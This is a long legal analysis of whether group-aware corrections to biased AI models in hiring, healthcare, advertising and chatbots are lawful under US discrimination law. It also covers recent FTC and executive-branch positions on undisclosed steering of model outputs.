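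The decision leaves little room for exceptions. "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it," Chief Justice Roberts wrote. He found that, outside university admissions, the Court had accepted only two interests as compelling enough for government to classify people by race. One is preventing serious and imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot. The other is remedying specific, identified instances of discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute.

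The reasoning reaches well beyond universities. Equal protection binds every public body, so a welfare office that adjusted a fraud model's scores by race would face the same test. The Court applied the constitutional standard to Harvard, a private university, because it takes federal money and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids recipients of federal funds to discriminate by race, colour or national origin. A private hospital that takes federal funds and adjusts a triage model by race could expect the same treatment. The decision isn't binding authority for an ordinary employer, because Title VII governs employers and the Court was not interpreting Title VII. Opponents of group-aware corrections can still cite it as a guide to the Court's thinking.

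For employers, the more direct precedent is Marlean Ames's case against the Ohio Department of Youth Services, which she alleged had demoted her and denied her a promotion because she is heterosexual. Some appeal courts required majority-group plaintiffs like her to produce extra evidence, known as "background circumstances", suggesting that their employer discriminated against the majority. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement on 5 June 2025. Justice Jackson wrote that Congress, by protecting every individual, had "left no room for courts to impose special requirements on majority-group plaintiffs alone", quoted in OPB's *Supreme Court makes it easier to claim ‘reverse discrimination’ in employment* (2025).

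Because Jackson is one of the Court's liberals, her opinion makes the point about individuals harder to dismiss as a conservative theory. Boden (2025), in *Discrimination is discrimination is discrimination*, written for the libertarian Pacific Legal Foundation, said the result surprised no one. The ruling's practical effect is modest, however. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *No. 23-1039* shows that the justices sent the case back to the lower court, so they did not decide whether Ohio had discriminated. In *Despite Unanimous Ruling, Court Appears Split on Discrimination* (2025), Bloomberg Law points out that the rejected rule applied only at the first stage of a claim, and expects little change in most cases. A man who loses a job because of a corrected model now faces the same initial burden as a woman who loses one because of an uncorrected model, but he still has to prove that his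 sex was the reason.

### What can still justify a race-conscious remedy

The latest major ruling is *Louisiana v. Callais*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 29 April 2026. A federal judge had found that Louisiana's map of congressional districts probably violated the Voting Rights Act because it lacked a second district with a Black majority. The state tried to satisfy the court by drawing a new map with a second such district, but other voters challenged the map. The Supreme Court struck it down by six votes to three as a racial gerrymander, because the majority now read the Act more narrowly and concluded that it had never required the second district.

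The decision mostly restates older law on remedies. A government that uses race to repair past discrimination must identify the specific discrimination and the extent of the injury, and it must have a strong basis in evidence that its remedy is necessary. General discrimination across an industry or region is not enough, and neither are the lingering effects of discrimination in society. So a public agency could not justify a race-based adjustment to a model by saying that the training data reflects an unequal country. It would need evidence of particular violations, which is close to what Ho proposed, and it would have little room for error.

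Before *Callais*, the Court had assumed for more than 30 years that a state could use race in drawing districts if it had good reason to think the Voting Rights Act required it. The *Callais* majority confirmed that complying with the Act can be a compelling interest, but only under its narrower reading of the Act, which requires circumstances strongly suggesting intentional discrimination. In the New Haven case, the Court expressly left open whether fear of disparate-impact liability could ever justify racial discrimination under the Constitution. After *Callais*, a city that corrects its hiring model by race to avoid such liability has a weaker defence than before.

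*Callais* is a voting case and decides nothing about private employers, but one part of it may well come up in disputes about algorithms. Challengers to an electoral map use computers to generate thousands or even millions of alternatives, much as a developer retrains a model many times to find one with a smaller racial gap. The majority held that an alternative map has no value as evidence if race was a criterion in drawing it. If courts applied that rule to hiring, they might disregard an alternative model whose developer had built a penalty for racial gaps into the training. They might still accept a model that came from ordinary retraining and was only afterwards found to have a smaller gap.

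### Which corrections the argument reaches

In employment, separate thresholds are almost certainly unlawful, as are adding points by group and re-ranking applicants after seeing who passed. The wording of the 1991 ban covers all three methods if the model counts as a test. An employer also breaks the law by throwing out a model's finished results because of their racial make-up, unless it has the strong evidence that New Haven lacked.

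A model that takes group membership as an input is almost as vulnerable, even with a single pass mark. Reweighting that raises one applicant's chances and lowers another's because of their groups, as in the earlier example, is ordinary disparate treatment. By the same reasoning, so is an uncorrected model's use of race or sex as an input, so this view does not justify everything a model did before correction.

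The argument is harder to make when the developer uses group membership only in training, because it is then hard to identify anyone who lost a place because of their own group. In the admissions experiment by Lipton and colleagues, five women lost places under a correction that favoured women, which is particularly difficult to explain with a theory based on individual rights. Supporters of the theory can reply that the developer still chose the model for its effect on group totals, but the wrong would then lie in the purpose of the design rather than in the treatment of an applicant.

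The search for a less discriminatory alternative is the hardest correction to call discrimination, because Title VII makes an employer liable for refusing to adopt such an alternative. Congress evidently expected employers to adopt one. Anyone who calls the search discrimination has to argue that Congress required something unconstitutional, which is close to the Office of Legal Counsel's position.

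The view allows corrections that fix a fault for everybody. An employer could remove the penalty for women's colleges from a model like Amazon's, for example, because the penalty has nothing to do with the job. Similarly, when candidates challenged a question, the New Haven consultants threw it out and gave everyone credit for it. An employer can also recruit more widely, since the majority in the New Haven case expressly left room for efforts to give every group a fair chance to apply.

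Only the 1991 ban applies directly to a correction. The rest of the argument against AI developers depends on analogy with exams, admissions and voting maps, because none of the four Supreme Court cases concerned a model that a company had debiased.

### Designing a model before anyone relies on it

Critics object that New Haven cancelled a finished exam, whereas a developer usually corrects a model before anyone has been scored. The firefighters had studied for months under announced rules, and some could name the promotion they had lost, but nobody has prepared for an unreleased model. The 60 people in the example lose a place only in comparison with another model that the firm was never obliged to use.

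The majority opinion supports this objection. The majority wrote that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design it to provide a fair opportunity for everyone regardless of race. They also wrote approvingly of the care New Haven took over racial participation in designing the exams. Scholars who defend race-aware design emphasize this passage.

Defenders of the stricter view read Ricci v. DeStefano more narrowly. They argue that the consultants oversampled minority firefighters to learn what the job involved, which is different from choosing questions by how many people of each race would get them right. Justice Scalia went further in his concurrence. He imagined an employer who avoids an open quota but designs his hiring practices to reach the same numbers, and concluded that the discrimination is still intentional and has only moved "one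 step up the chain". By that logic, a government could not force employers to do this either. The Justice Department reasons similarly in its complaint over Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law.

They can also point out that the majority said the firefighters' injury arose only "in part" from their expectations. Broken expectations made the harm worse, but a person can suffer discrimination without having been promised anything, as Harvard's rejected applicants did.

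The objection fails for separate thresholds, because the 1991 ban applies even if the employer announces the two pass marks years in advance. It is much stronger for blind training and for a search carried out before launch. No other justice joined Scalia's concurrence, and the majority opinion allows at least some attention to race in design. The current Court might well agree with Scalia, but it has not yet said so about employers.

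Timing is also less clear for software than for an exam. Firms retrain their models repeatedly, often after seeing whom the last version selected. A firm that notices a gap, retrains its model and re-ranks the same applicants is in much the same position as New Haven. If it lets the original decisions stand and uses the new version only for later applicants, it can argue that it is designing the next test.

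## The case that correcting a biased model is lawful and sometimes required

Defenders of correction usually start with models that score some people inaccurately. They argue that nobody is entitled to benefit from such an error, so a developer who fixes it has not discriminated against anyone, even if finding the error meant looking at race or sex.

The clearest example comes from medicine. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial model that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The model never received a patient's race. It predicted each patient's future cost, which its maker treated as a sign of medical need. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had worse access to care. A Black patient therefore had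 to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

At the score that triggered automatic referral, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cut-off. The researchers calculated that the share would have been 46.5% if the programme had selected patients by how ill they were.

The researchers then trained two models on the same data, one to predict cost and one to predict active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. With the maker's help, the researchers also built a version that predicted both health and cost. It reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84%.

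This correction changed what the model predicts and applied the same rule to everyone. The researchers used race only to find the fault, so even people who hold the strict view have little to object to. But few corrections are this easy to defend. The researchers had medical records that showed how ill each patient was, whereas an employer rarely learns how good its rejected applicants would have been. The original model also predicted cost quite well, and was wrong only because the hospitals wanted to help the sickest patients.

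### Whether a race-aware choice is discrimination at all

*Race-Aware Algorithms* (Kim, 2022) extends this reasoning to many other design choices. Kim argues that a developer can consider race while building a model without making any later decision because of it, in which case the developer has nothing to justify.

Kim draws a legal analogy to recruitment. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, a man complained that his employer had advertised a post nationally to attract a more diverse field, and then hired a woman. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that having to compete against more qualified people is not a harm the law recognises. The wider search lowered his chances, but the employer still chose on qualifications.

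The argument also relies on model multiplicity. A man who says he didn't get a job because of a correction is comparing the corrected model with one particular alternative. Kim points out that another, equally good uncorrected model might have rejected him too.

On this basis, Kim considers it lawful to collect more data on an under-represented group, or to drop supervisors' ratings that mark down equally productive Black employees. Separate cut-offs designed to equalise selection rates are probably unlawful. Training a model with data on group membership, but withholding that data when the model makes decisions, falls between the two. Kim thinks a developer who can explain why a feature is unreliable has a better defence than one whose software removes features until the groups' results match.

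Kim's boldest claim is that a model may sometimes use race when it scores people. Suppose that unstable housing predicts reoffending less well for Black defendants than for white ones. A model that doesn't account for race would then overstate the risk for Black defendants with unstable housing. Including race as an input would let the model weight housing correctly for each group, without race alone determining anyone's result.

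Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, disagrees about the starting point. Bent imagines an employer that tells its software to pick good employees while following a race-aware fairness rule. A person gave that instruction, so the employer acted intentionally. A rejected applicant who obtained the code in a lawsuit could delete the rule, rerun the model and see whether the result changed.

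Bent's test is more convincing when a firm corrects a model it already uses, because the old version provides a real baseline and is probably still in the firm's files. Kim's objection is stronger when the firm considered fairness from the start and never had an uncorrected model.

### Rulings that allowed a redesign

Several courts have accepted changes that were neutral in form but had a racial aim. In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), a county on Long Island had agreed with the Justice Department to produce a police exam with less disparate impact. More than 25,000 people took a test with 25 parts. Experts then chose nine parts to count, aiming to predict performance with a smaller racial gap. The Second Circuit upheld the exam because the county had scored everyone the same way. It held that wanting to reduce harm to Black applicants is different from wanting to harm white ones.

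*Hayden* resembles a search for a less discriminatory alternative, since the experts compared many versions of the test and kept one that worked well with a smaller gap between groups. But they chose it after candidates had sat the test, which has been risky since the New Haven ruling. The court that decided *Hayden* gave safer support in 2013, when it let Buffalo replace an old police promotion exam with a new one and distinguished a general overhaul of a test from throwing out particular people's results.

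Courts have also accepted banding, which treats scores as tied when the difference between them is too small to mean anything. In *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago* (2001), the Seventh Circuit compared banding to ordinary ways of simplifying scores, but warned that a city could not adopt bands to make Black candidates' scores look higher. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit let San Francisco's police department count race when choosing among officers in the same band, a practice that would be very hard to defend today.

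Banding suits AI models because their scores often look more precise than they are. A firm could treat applicants who score 0.71 and 0.69 as equal and choose between them at random. If the firm set the band's width before scoring anyone, and based that width on the model's measured error, it would have a good answer to the Seventh Circuit's warning.

The most important recent ruling is *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*. In 2020 the board dropped the entrance exam for a selective public school in Virginia and guaranteed places to the top 1.5% of pupils at each middle school. Asian American pupils' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. Their parents and other opponents sued, but in May 2023 the Fourth Circuit ruled two to one for the board.

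The majority noted that Asian American pupils still received a larger share of offers than their share of applications, which was about 49%. It refused to compare the new policy's results with the old policy's, because that would turn the old results into a quota. Kim makes a similar point about models. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, objected that the majority's reasoning would let an institution deliberately hold back any group as long as that group remained successful.

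Before the Supreme Court's 2023 admissions ruling, Kim predicted that it would probably concern only higher education. The ruling did concern race in individual admissions, and the Court left the Virginia school's policy in place by refusing to hear that case. *Callais*, the 2026 voting case, is a greater threat to the argument that correction is lawful. The Office of Legal Counsel cites it for the rule that strict scrutiny applies whenever race "played a role" in a government decision. The Office concludes, citing Alito's dissent from the refusal to hear the Virginia case, that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

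That conclusion goes beyond the facts of *Callais*, in which the state had set out to draw a district with a Black majority. Kim's view therefore still holds for repairs to data and for changes to what a model predicts, but it is doubtful for automated training toward a racial target. An employer that used race as an input when scoring applicants would probably lose, however strong its statistical case.

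### Correction as lawful affirmative action

Bent accepts much of the strict view. A race-aware fairness rule looks like disparate treatment, and the exception in the New Haven case probably doesn't help because it requires strong evidence that the uncorrected model is unlawful. A model that really predicts good performance may be lawful even if its results are lopsided.

Bent relies instead on an older exception for voluntary affirmative action. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), Kaiser Aluminum had reserved half the places in a training programme for Black workers. Black workers held 1.83% of skilled craft jobs at the plant but made up 39% of the local labour force. The Supreme Court upheld the plan, and in 1987 it extended the reasoning to affirmative action based on sex. Under these cases, an employer may respond to an obvious imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs. The employer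 must not needlessly damage other workers' interests, and a plan that reserves places must be temporary.

A technology company with few female engineers could fit its model into such a plan, but a company with a balanced workforce could not, even if tests showed that its new model would reject women unfairly. Bent would extend the exception to cover the second company, as long as the predicted gap was large enough to start a disparate-impact case.

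This proposal relied partly on EEOC guidelines from 1979, which allowed affirmative action in response to the likely effects of a planned practice. The EEOC (2026) voted on 29 June to rescind them, arguing that Title VII gives every individual the same protection. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), the change took effect on 6 July, and employers can no longer defend themselves by showing they relied on the guidelines in good faith.

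J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the rescission does not overturn the Supreme Court's two decisions. Lower courts must still follow them, but the defence is weaker than when Bent wrote. In 2026 the Third Circuit held in *Massey v. Borough of Bergenfield* that a preference for diversity does not justify an employment decision. The Office of Legal Counsel also suggests that *Ames* and other recent rulings may have undermined *Weber*, without stating this as its own view. An employer that used Bent's defence now would risk having the Supreme Court reject it.

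The defence would also fail if the 1991 ban on adjusting test scores applied. A federal appeals court held in 2006 that even a valid affirmative action plan can't use separate cut-offs on a test. But Bent argues that most hiring models are not "employment related tests". Congress used the broader phrase "employment practice" elsewhere in the 1991 Act, and it could have done so here.

The history of the ban partly supports this reading. Congress was reacting to the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the Labor Department used to refer people to jobs. The department converted each score into a percentile within the candidate's own racial group, so a raw score of 300 might put a white candidate at the 45th percentile and a Black candidate at the 83rd. Kim agrees that a model built on employment histories may fall outside the ban. But a scored online game or questionnaire, which many hiring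 products include, looks much more like a test.

### Remedies for an agency's own discrimination

Public bodies also have to satisfy the Constitution. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) think most methods for making models fair would violate it. When they wrote, universities could consider race only as part of an individual judgement, without giving it a fixed number of points, but a model has to attach numbers to whatever it considers. Ho and Xiang doubt that withholding race during scoring solves the problem, because it makes the model less accurate, and a less accurate method is hard to call narrowly tailored.

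In the government contracting cases that they recommend instead, cities relied on disparity studies, which compare minority-owned firms' share of qualified local firms with their share of contracts. If a study showed that the city had contributed to the gap, courts sometimes let the city accept somewhat higher bids from minority-owned firms.

Ho and Xiang would calibrate a model in the same way. Suppose a university found that its preference for the children of alumni had put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points. A 20-point correction would rest on evidence about the university's own conduct. The developer can also use this method to determine how large the correction should be, which most fairness techniques leave open.

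The 2023 admissions ruling supported the choice to argue from remedying specific past discrimination, because it kept that justification while closing off diversity. Courts have since made the remedy harder to use. In July 2023 a federal court in Tennessee stopped the Small Business Administration from presuming that members of certain racial groups were disadvantaged, because the government had not tied the presumption to specific discrimination. The decision in *Callais* requires similar precision.

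Kim objects that few agencies will assemble proof of their own discrimination, because doing so would give their victims the evidence to sue them. Many faults also come from careless modelling unrelated to past official wrongdoing. Ho and Xiang acknowledge that if an agency trained a hiring model on a technology company's records, it could not easily show that it was responsible for the bias in them.

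This approach seems most useful when someone else has already established the wrongdoing. For example, a city might have trained a policing model on arrest records from years when, according to a court, its officers discriminated. The city could measure how much those arrests distorted the model and correct it by that amount.

The disagreement between these scholars affects who must prove what. In Kim's account, a rejected applicant must first show that race caused the rejection. Bent would require the employer to produce an affirmative action plan once the applicant showed that race had entered the decision, and the applicant would then have to prove the plan invalid. Ho and Xiang would require an agency to have strong evidence of its own discrimination before changing the model.

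### When the law requires a correction

No general federal statute requires private companies to remove bias from their models. Disparate-impact law works indirectly, by making an employer liable if it keeps using certain selection methods. In *Griggs*, the case that created the doctrine, a power company required a high school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test, although neither had much to do with doing the job well.

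Once an applicant shows that a particular practice causes a gap between groups, the employer must prove business necessity. Bent reports that many scholars expect AI models to meet that test almost automatically, because developers design them to predict good performance. The duty to correct would then depend on whether the applicant can prove that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative. Laufer and colleagues showed that such alternatives nearly always exist in theory, but the applicant has to identify one that works.

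In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act also covers disparate impact. A charity had accused Texas of concentrating subsidised housing in Black inner-city areas. The Court limited such claims by requiring more than a statistical gap, leaving defendants room to pursue legitimate aims, and telling courts to prefer race-neutral remedies. But Justice Kennedy added that being aware of race while trying to solve a problem does not by itself make the solution unlawful.

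#### Meta's advertising system

The settlement of the Justice Department's 2022 case against Meta went further than most by requiring the company to build a correction that uses estimates of race. Meta's Variance Reduction System compares the people who have seen a housing ad with the larger group the advertiser wanted to reach. It estimates race in aggregate from surnames and locations. If the two groups differ too much, the system changes Meta's bids in the ad auction so that later viewers narrow the difference.

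The agreement required the difference to be 10% or less by the end of 2023 for 91.7% of housing ads when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race. Meta also paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Act allowed.

The case shows that a large company could run such a system and that the federal government once considered it a proper remedy. It has little value as precedent because Meta settled and no court decided whether its original system was illegal or whether the correction was constitutional. The Justice Department would probably not ask for the same terms today.

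#### Mobley v. Workday

The leading case about hiring software is still in progress. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools. He says he received no offers (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025). He sued Workday, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

In July 2024 the court dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but kept the claim of disparate impact. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court thought Workday could be the employers' agent, though not an employer itself, because its customers had plausibly handed over their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. This matters for corrections because the software company can usually change the model, while its customers often can't.

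The court let the age claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action in May 2025. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the group may include millions of applicants. In January 2026 Workday argued that federal age law protects only existing employees from disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have agreed with that reading. Judge Rita Lin still allowed applicants to bring the claim.

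On 22 June 2026 Workday failed to get the claims under California law removed from the case, and on 6 July Lin refused to let it appeal immediately on the age question, as Law360 reports. The rulings up to then decided only that the applicants may try to prove that the software discriminates, which nobody had yet done.

The age claims are the largest part of the Workday case and the least exposed to the constitutional attack on disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left them alone because courts do not treat age classifications with the same suspicion as racial ones. The 1991 ban on adjusting scores also does not mention age, and in 2004 the Supreme Court held that the federal age law allows employers to favour older workers over younger ones. Workday could therefore adjust a model in favour of older applicants with much less legal risk than if it adjusted by race.

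### How much of the duty is left

In Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allows. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the EEOC had earlier supported Mobley and cited its own AI guidance, which it later deleted. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so the effect varies by field.

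| Field | Federal retreat | Who can still bring a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The EEOC dropped disparate impact from its enforcement in 2025 | Workers and applicants, under Title VII |
| Housing | The housing department proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate-impact rules | Tenants and buyers, under the Fair Housing Act |
| Lending | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its main rule | Borrowers, if courts keep reading it into the credit statute |
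| Programmes that the Justice Department funds | The department deleted disparate impact from its Title VI rules in December 2025 | Nobody under those rules |

The duty has weakened most in federally funded programs. Title VI bans only intentional discrimination, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private people could not sue to enforce the broader regulations. When the Justice Department removed those regulations, it ended both the duty and its own power to enforce it. In the other three fields, private plaintiffs can still sue, but they have to pay for the case and gather the evidence themselves, which is a serious obstacle when the evidence is inside a company's model.

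The Office of Legal Counsel also wants to make such suits harder to win. It would presume that common requirements such as aptitude tests and background checks are job-related, and accept any practice that reasonably serves a valid business purpose. An applicant who proposed an alternative would have to prove that it was just as effective and no more costly. If the cost was reasonably debatable, the employer would win. Crowell & Moring expects future court challenges to disparate impact to use these arguments (*DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026).

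Even this narrow version leaves some duty to correct an AI model, since searches like the one by Hays and colleagues often find models with smaller gaps at little cost. A firm that refused an equally accurate model it already had could hardly object to the expense. But the Office of Legal Counsel regards a neutral change as discrimination if a government makes it, or presses an employer to make it, to alter the racial balance. An employer probably could not adopt the better model to avoid liability without raising that objection.

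Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the DOJ opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. A firm that stops testing has fewer documents that a white or male applicant could use against it in a lawsuit, but if its model is unlawful, the firm won't know until someone else finds out.

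State law gives employers a strong reason to continue. The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC's Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* stresses that the federal opinion has no authority over state agencies, many of which enforce disparate-impact rules of their own. Some states have strengthened theirs during the federal retreat:

- California's rules on automated hiring systems took effect in October 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law, including disparate impact, to such systems.
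- New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 that cover jobs, housing and lending, and that deal with automated tools.
- New York wrote disparate impact into its employment discrimination statute in the same month.
- Illinois has since January 2026 forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group.

States such as New Jersey and Illinois are large enough to matter to any company that sells one hiring model nationwide. But complying with their laws does not protect the company from a federal disparate-treatment claim, so a correction made to satisfy them still has to avoid treating individual applicants differently by race or sex.

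## The case that undisclosed steering deceives users

A correction can comply with every discrimination law and still mislead the people who rely on the model. Suppose a user asks a chatbot who made the main discoveries in a branch of chemistry. The developer has trained the chatbot to name more women than the record supports, because textbooks long left women out. The user assumes the list is the most accurate answer the chatbot can give, so despite the developer's good intentions, the user now believes something false and has no reason to check it.

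People who call undisclosed steering deceptive argue that anyone who sells a product for answering questions has taken on the user's aim of getting the right answer. A developer who secretly trains the model toward another aim breaks that commitment, even if the other aim is good. Users can rarely tell, because a steered answer reads as fluently as any other and most people see only one answer to their question. Newspaper readers, by contrast, can compare papers whose politics they know.

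The argument is stronger because people rely heavily on these answers. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment to the FTC from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), cites Pew Research Center findings that about half of American adults use chatbots and 60% read the AI summaries in search results. People who see a summary click on one of its sources only 1% of the time.

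This position is milder than the view that group-aware corrections are discrimination, because a developer can keep almost any correction it discloses. But it also covers chatbots, which don't select anyone for anything, and it can apply to corrections that discrimination law allows.

### What federal agencies ask of suppliers

The US government has written a version of this view into its purchasing rules. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool and bars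 developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into its outputs.

The neutrality principle has an exception for judgements "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A model is therefore allowed to give a one-sided answer to a civil servant who asks for the best arguments against a carbon tax. The wording also seems to allow a slant from a system prompt, if users can easily read that prompt. The exception doesn't apply to the truth-seeking principle, so a vendor could not excuse false dates by publishing the instruction that produced them.

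Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply the order in memorandum M-26-04. Under Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, guides for users, and a way to report outputs that breach the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can also ask about:

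- training that affected the model's factual accuracy
- system prompts, especially those for questions with incomplete or disputed evidence
- the kinds of output that filters block
- the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests
- changes that a reseller made to the developer's model
- changes that anyone made to comply with the rules of a government other than the US federal government.

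The last item would reveal a correction made to satisfy a state law. The memorandum doesn't forbid such a correction, but it lets the agency find out about it before buying.

Agencies should make the terms they choose material to payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to fix a breach. The memorandum exempts national security systems, and it lapses in December 2027 unless Vought's office extends it. The memorandum's main weakness is that a vendor could probably meet the minimum requirements with documents it already publishes. Vendors provide details about filters and system prompts only if an agency asks, and they give them to the agency rather than directly to the people who use the model.

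### The FTC's draft

The FTC's draft would extend the idea from government contracts to the whole market. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC released the draft on 1 July 2026, almost four months late, and published it in the Federal Register six days later.

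The Commission argues that AI companies have promised their customers, explicitly or implicitly, "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists some of the marketing that the Commission cites, including Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The Commission also cites a figure that over 90% of users do not check a chatbot's answers.

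Under the three-part deception test, the chemistry chatbot's representation would be its implied promise to give the best available answer. That promise misleads a reasonable user who doesn't know that the developer has changed which chemists the chatbot names. The promise is material if the user, knowing about the change, would have trusted the list less or used another chatbot.

The company deceives users through what it claims about the chatbot, and the chatbot's list is only evidence that the claim was false. The privacy lawyer Moriarty emphasizes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) that bias alone is still not deception. Under the draft, though, a company that says nothing still implies that its chatbot is unbiased.

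The exemption for unintentional errors covers hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits, but a company could still be liable for misrepresenting how often they occur. The Commission also exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce material that the First Amendment doesn't protect. A company's motive doesn't otherwise excuse steering, and the Commission's examples of suspect steering include changes made under political or public pressure, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026).

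A company can avoid liability by disclosing the steering. According to an FTC summary reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the notice must make clear that the company is pursuing aims other than those users requested or would expect. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough. The further the model departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be.

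The draft's rule that obeying a state law is no defence to deception is well supported. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, criticises much of the document but accepts this point. Sayyed, a former director of the FTC's Office of Policy Planning, cites a 1976 appeals court ruling that the Commission could find a violation even if state law allowed the conduct. The Commission has since taken a similar position in health care, warning 24 large companies that obeying another federal agency's price disclosure rules does not protect them from a deception claim, according to *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*, a law firm's newsletter.

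The Federal Register still listed the FTC's draft as a proposal at the end of August 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Even a final version would not be a binding rule. But the FTC can already sue under Section 5, so a company that hides its steering faces some risk whether or not the FTC finalizes the draft.

### A reweighted résumé tool

Suppose a vendor sells a résumé-ranking tool to the firm in the example of 1,000 applicants and advertises that it "ranks applicants by how well they will do the job". The vendor reweighted the firm's past records so that groups A and B had equal hiring rates in the training data. The finished tool doesn't use group membership, and the vendor hasn't told the firm about the weights.

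The advertisement is an express claim about what the ranking measures, so the FTC would not need to infer a promise. Materiality would also be easy to show, because the firm has good reason to want to know which tool it is buying. A rejected applicant in A could bring a disparate-treatment claim against it because of the weights, and an applicant in B could bring a disparate-impact claim if the tool lacked them.

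Showing that the advertisement was false is harder. The weights may have made the ranking more accurate or less accurate, depending on why the firm had hired so few people from B, and the old records don't show the reason. The Commission is concerned with companies that intentionally produce "a worse output in service of another objective". It could use the vendor's code to prove that the vendor had another objective, but to prove that the output was worse, it would need evidence that hiring records seldom contain.

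The deception test can also count against a vendor that leaves its model uncorrected. The hospital model that predicted cost ranked Black patients below equally sick white patients. A vendor that sold this model as a measure of medical need would have misled hospitals more by not correcting it than by correcting it.

If the résumé vendor decides to disclose the weights, it has to choose what to write:

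| Notice | Likely result |
|---|---|
| "Our rankings comply with applicable law." | Probably too vague, because the buyer doesn't learn that the ranking has a second aim |
| "Our rankings put legal compliance ahead of accuracy." | Clear, but false if the weights made the ranking more accurate |
| "We weighted past hiring records so that both groups had equal hiring rates. In our tests, this changed 4% of shortlisting decisions." | Probably enough, if the vendor adds what it knows about accuracy and displays the notice prominently |

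Arnold & Porter consider it unclear whether a notice like the first would satisfy the Commission. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* suggests something similar to the second, a persistent notice that the system puts, for example, compliance with state law above users' expectations of accuracy. The third gives the employer facts it can use. The vendor would need to put that notice in the sales material and probably on the results screen, since the recruiter reading the ranking may never have seen the contract.

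In Arnold & Porter's reading, the draft might also require notice to people on whom a company uses a system, such as employees. For a hiring tool, that would presumably include applicants. Applicants usually have no dealings with the vendor, so the employer would have to pass the notice on. An applicant can't choose a different ranking tool, but might decide not to apply or might ask for a person to review the application.

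The notice creates a legal risk that the draft does little to address. A rejected applicant in A could quote the notice in a disparate-treatment lawsuit, so disclosure lowers the risk from the FTC but raises the risk under Title VII. Supporters of the deception view can reply that if a correction goes unchallenged only because nobody knows about it, it was already legally vulnerable. That reply is fair for separate thresholds but less so for a method like blind-at-decision reweighting, whose legality courts have not settled. There, a vendor might abandon a lawful correction to avoid publishing evidence against its customers.

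### Whether accuracy has a default setting

*Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ZwillGen, disputes the idea that developers take an accurate model and then distort it. Language models predict likely text from training data that contains both truth and error. Any accuracy they have comes from choices about data, fine-tuning and instructions, so there is no earlier accuracy for a developer to suppress.

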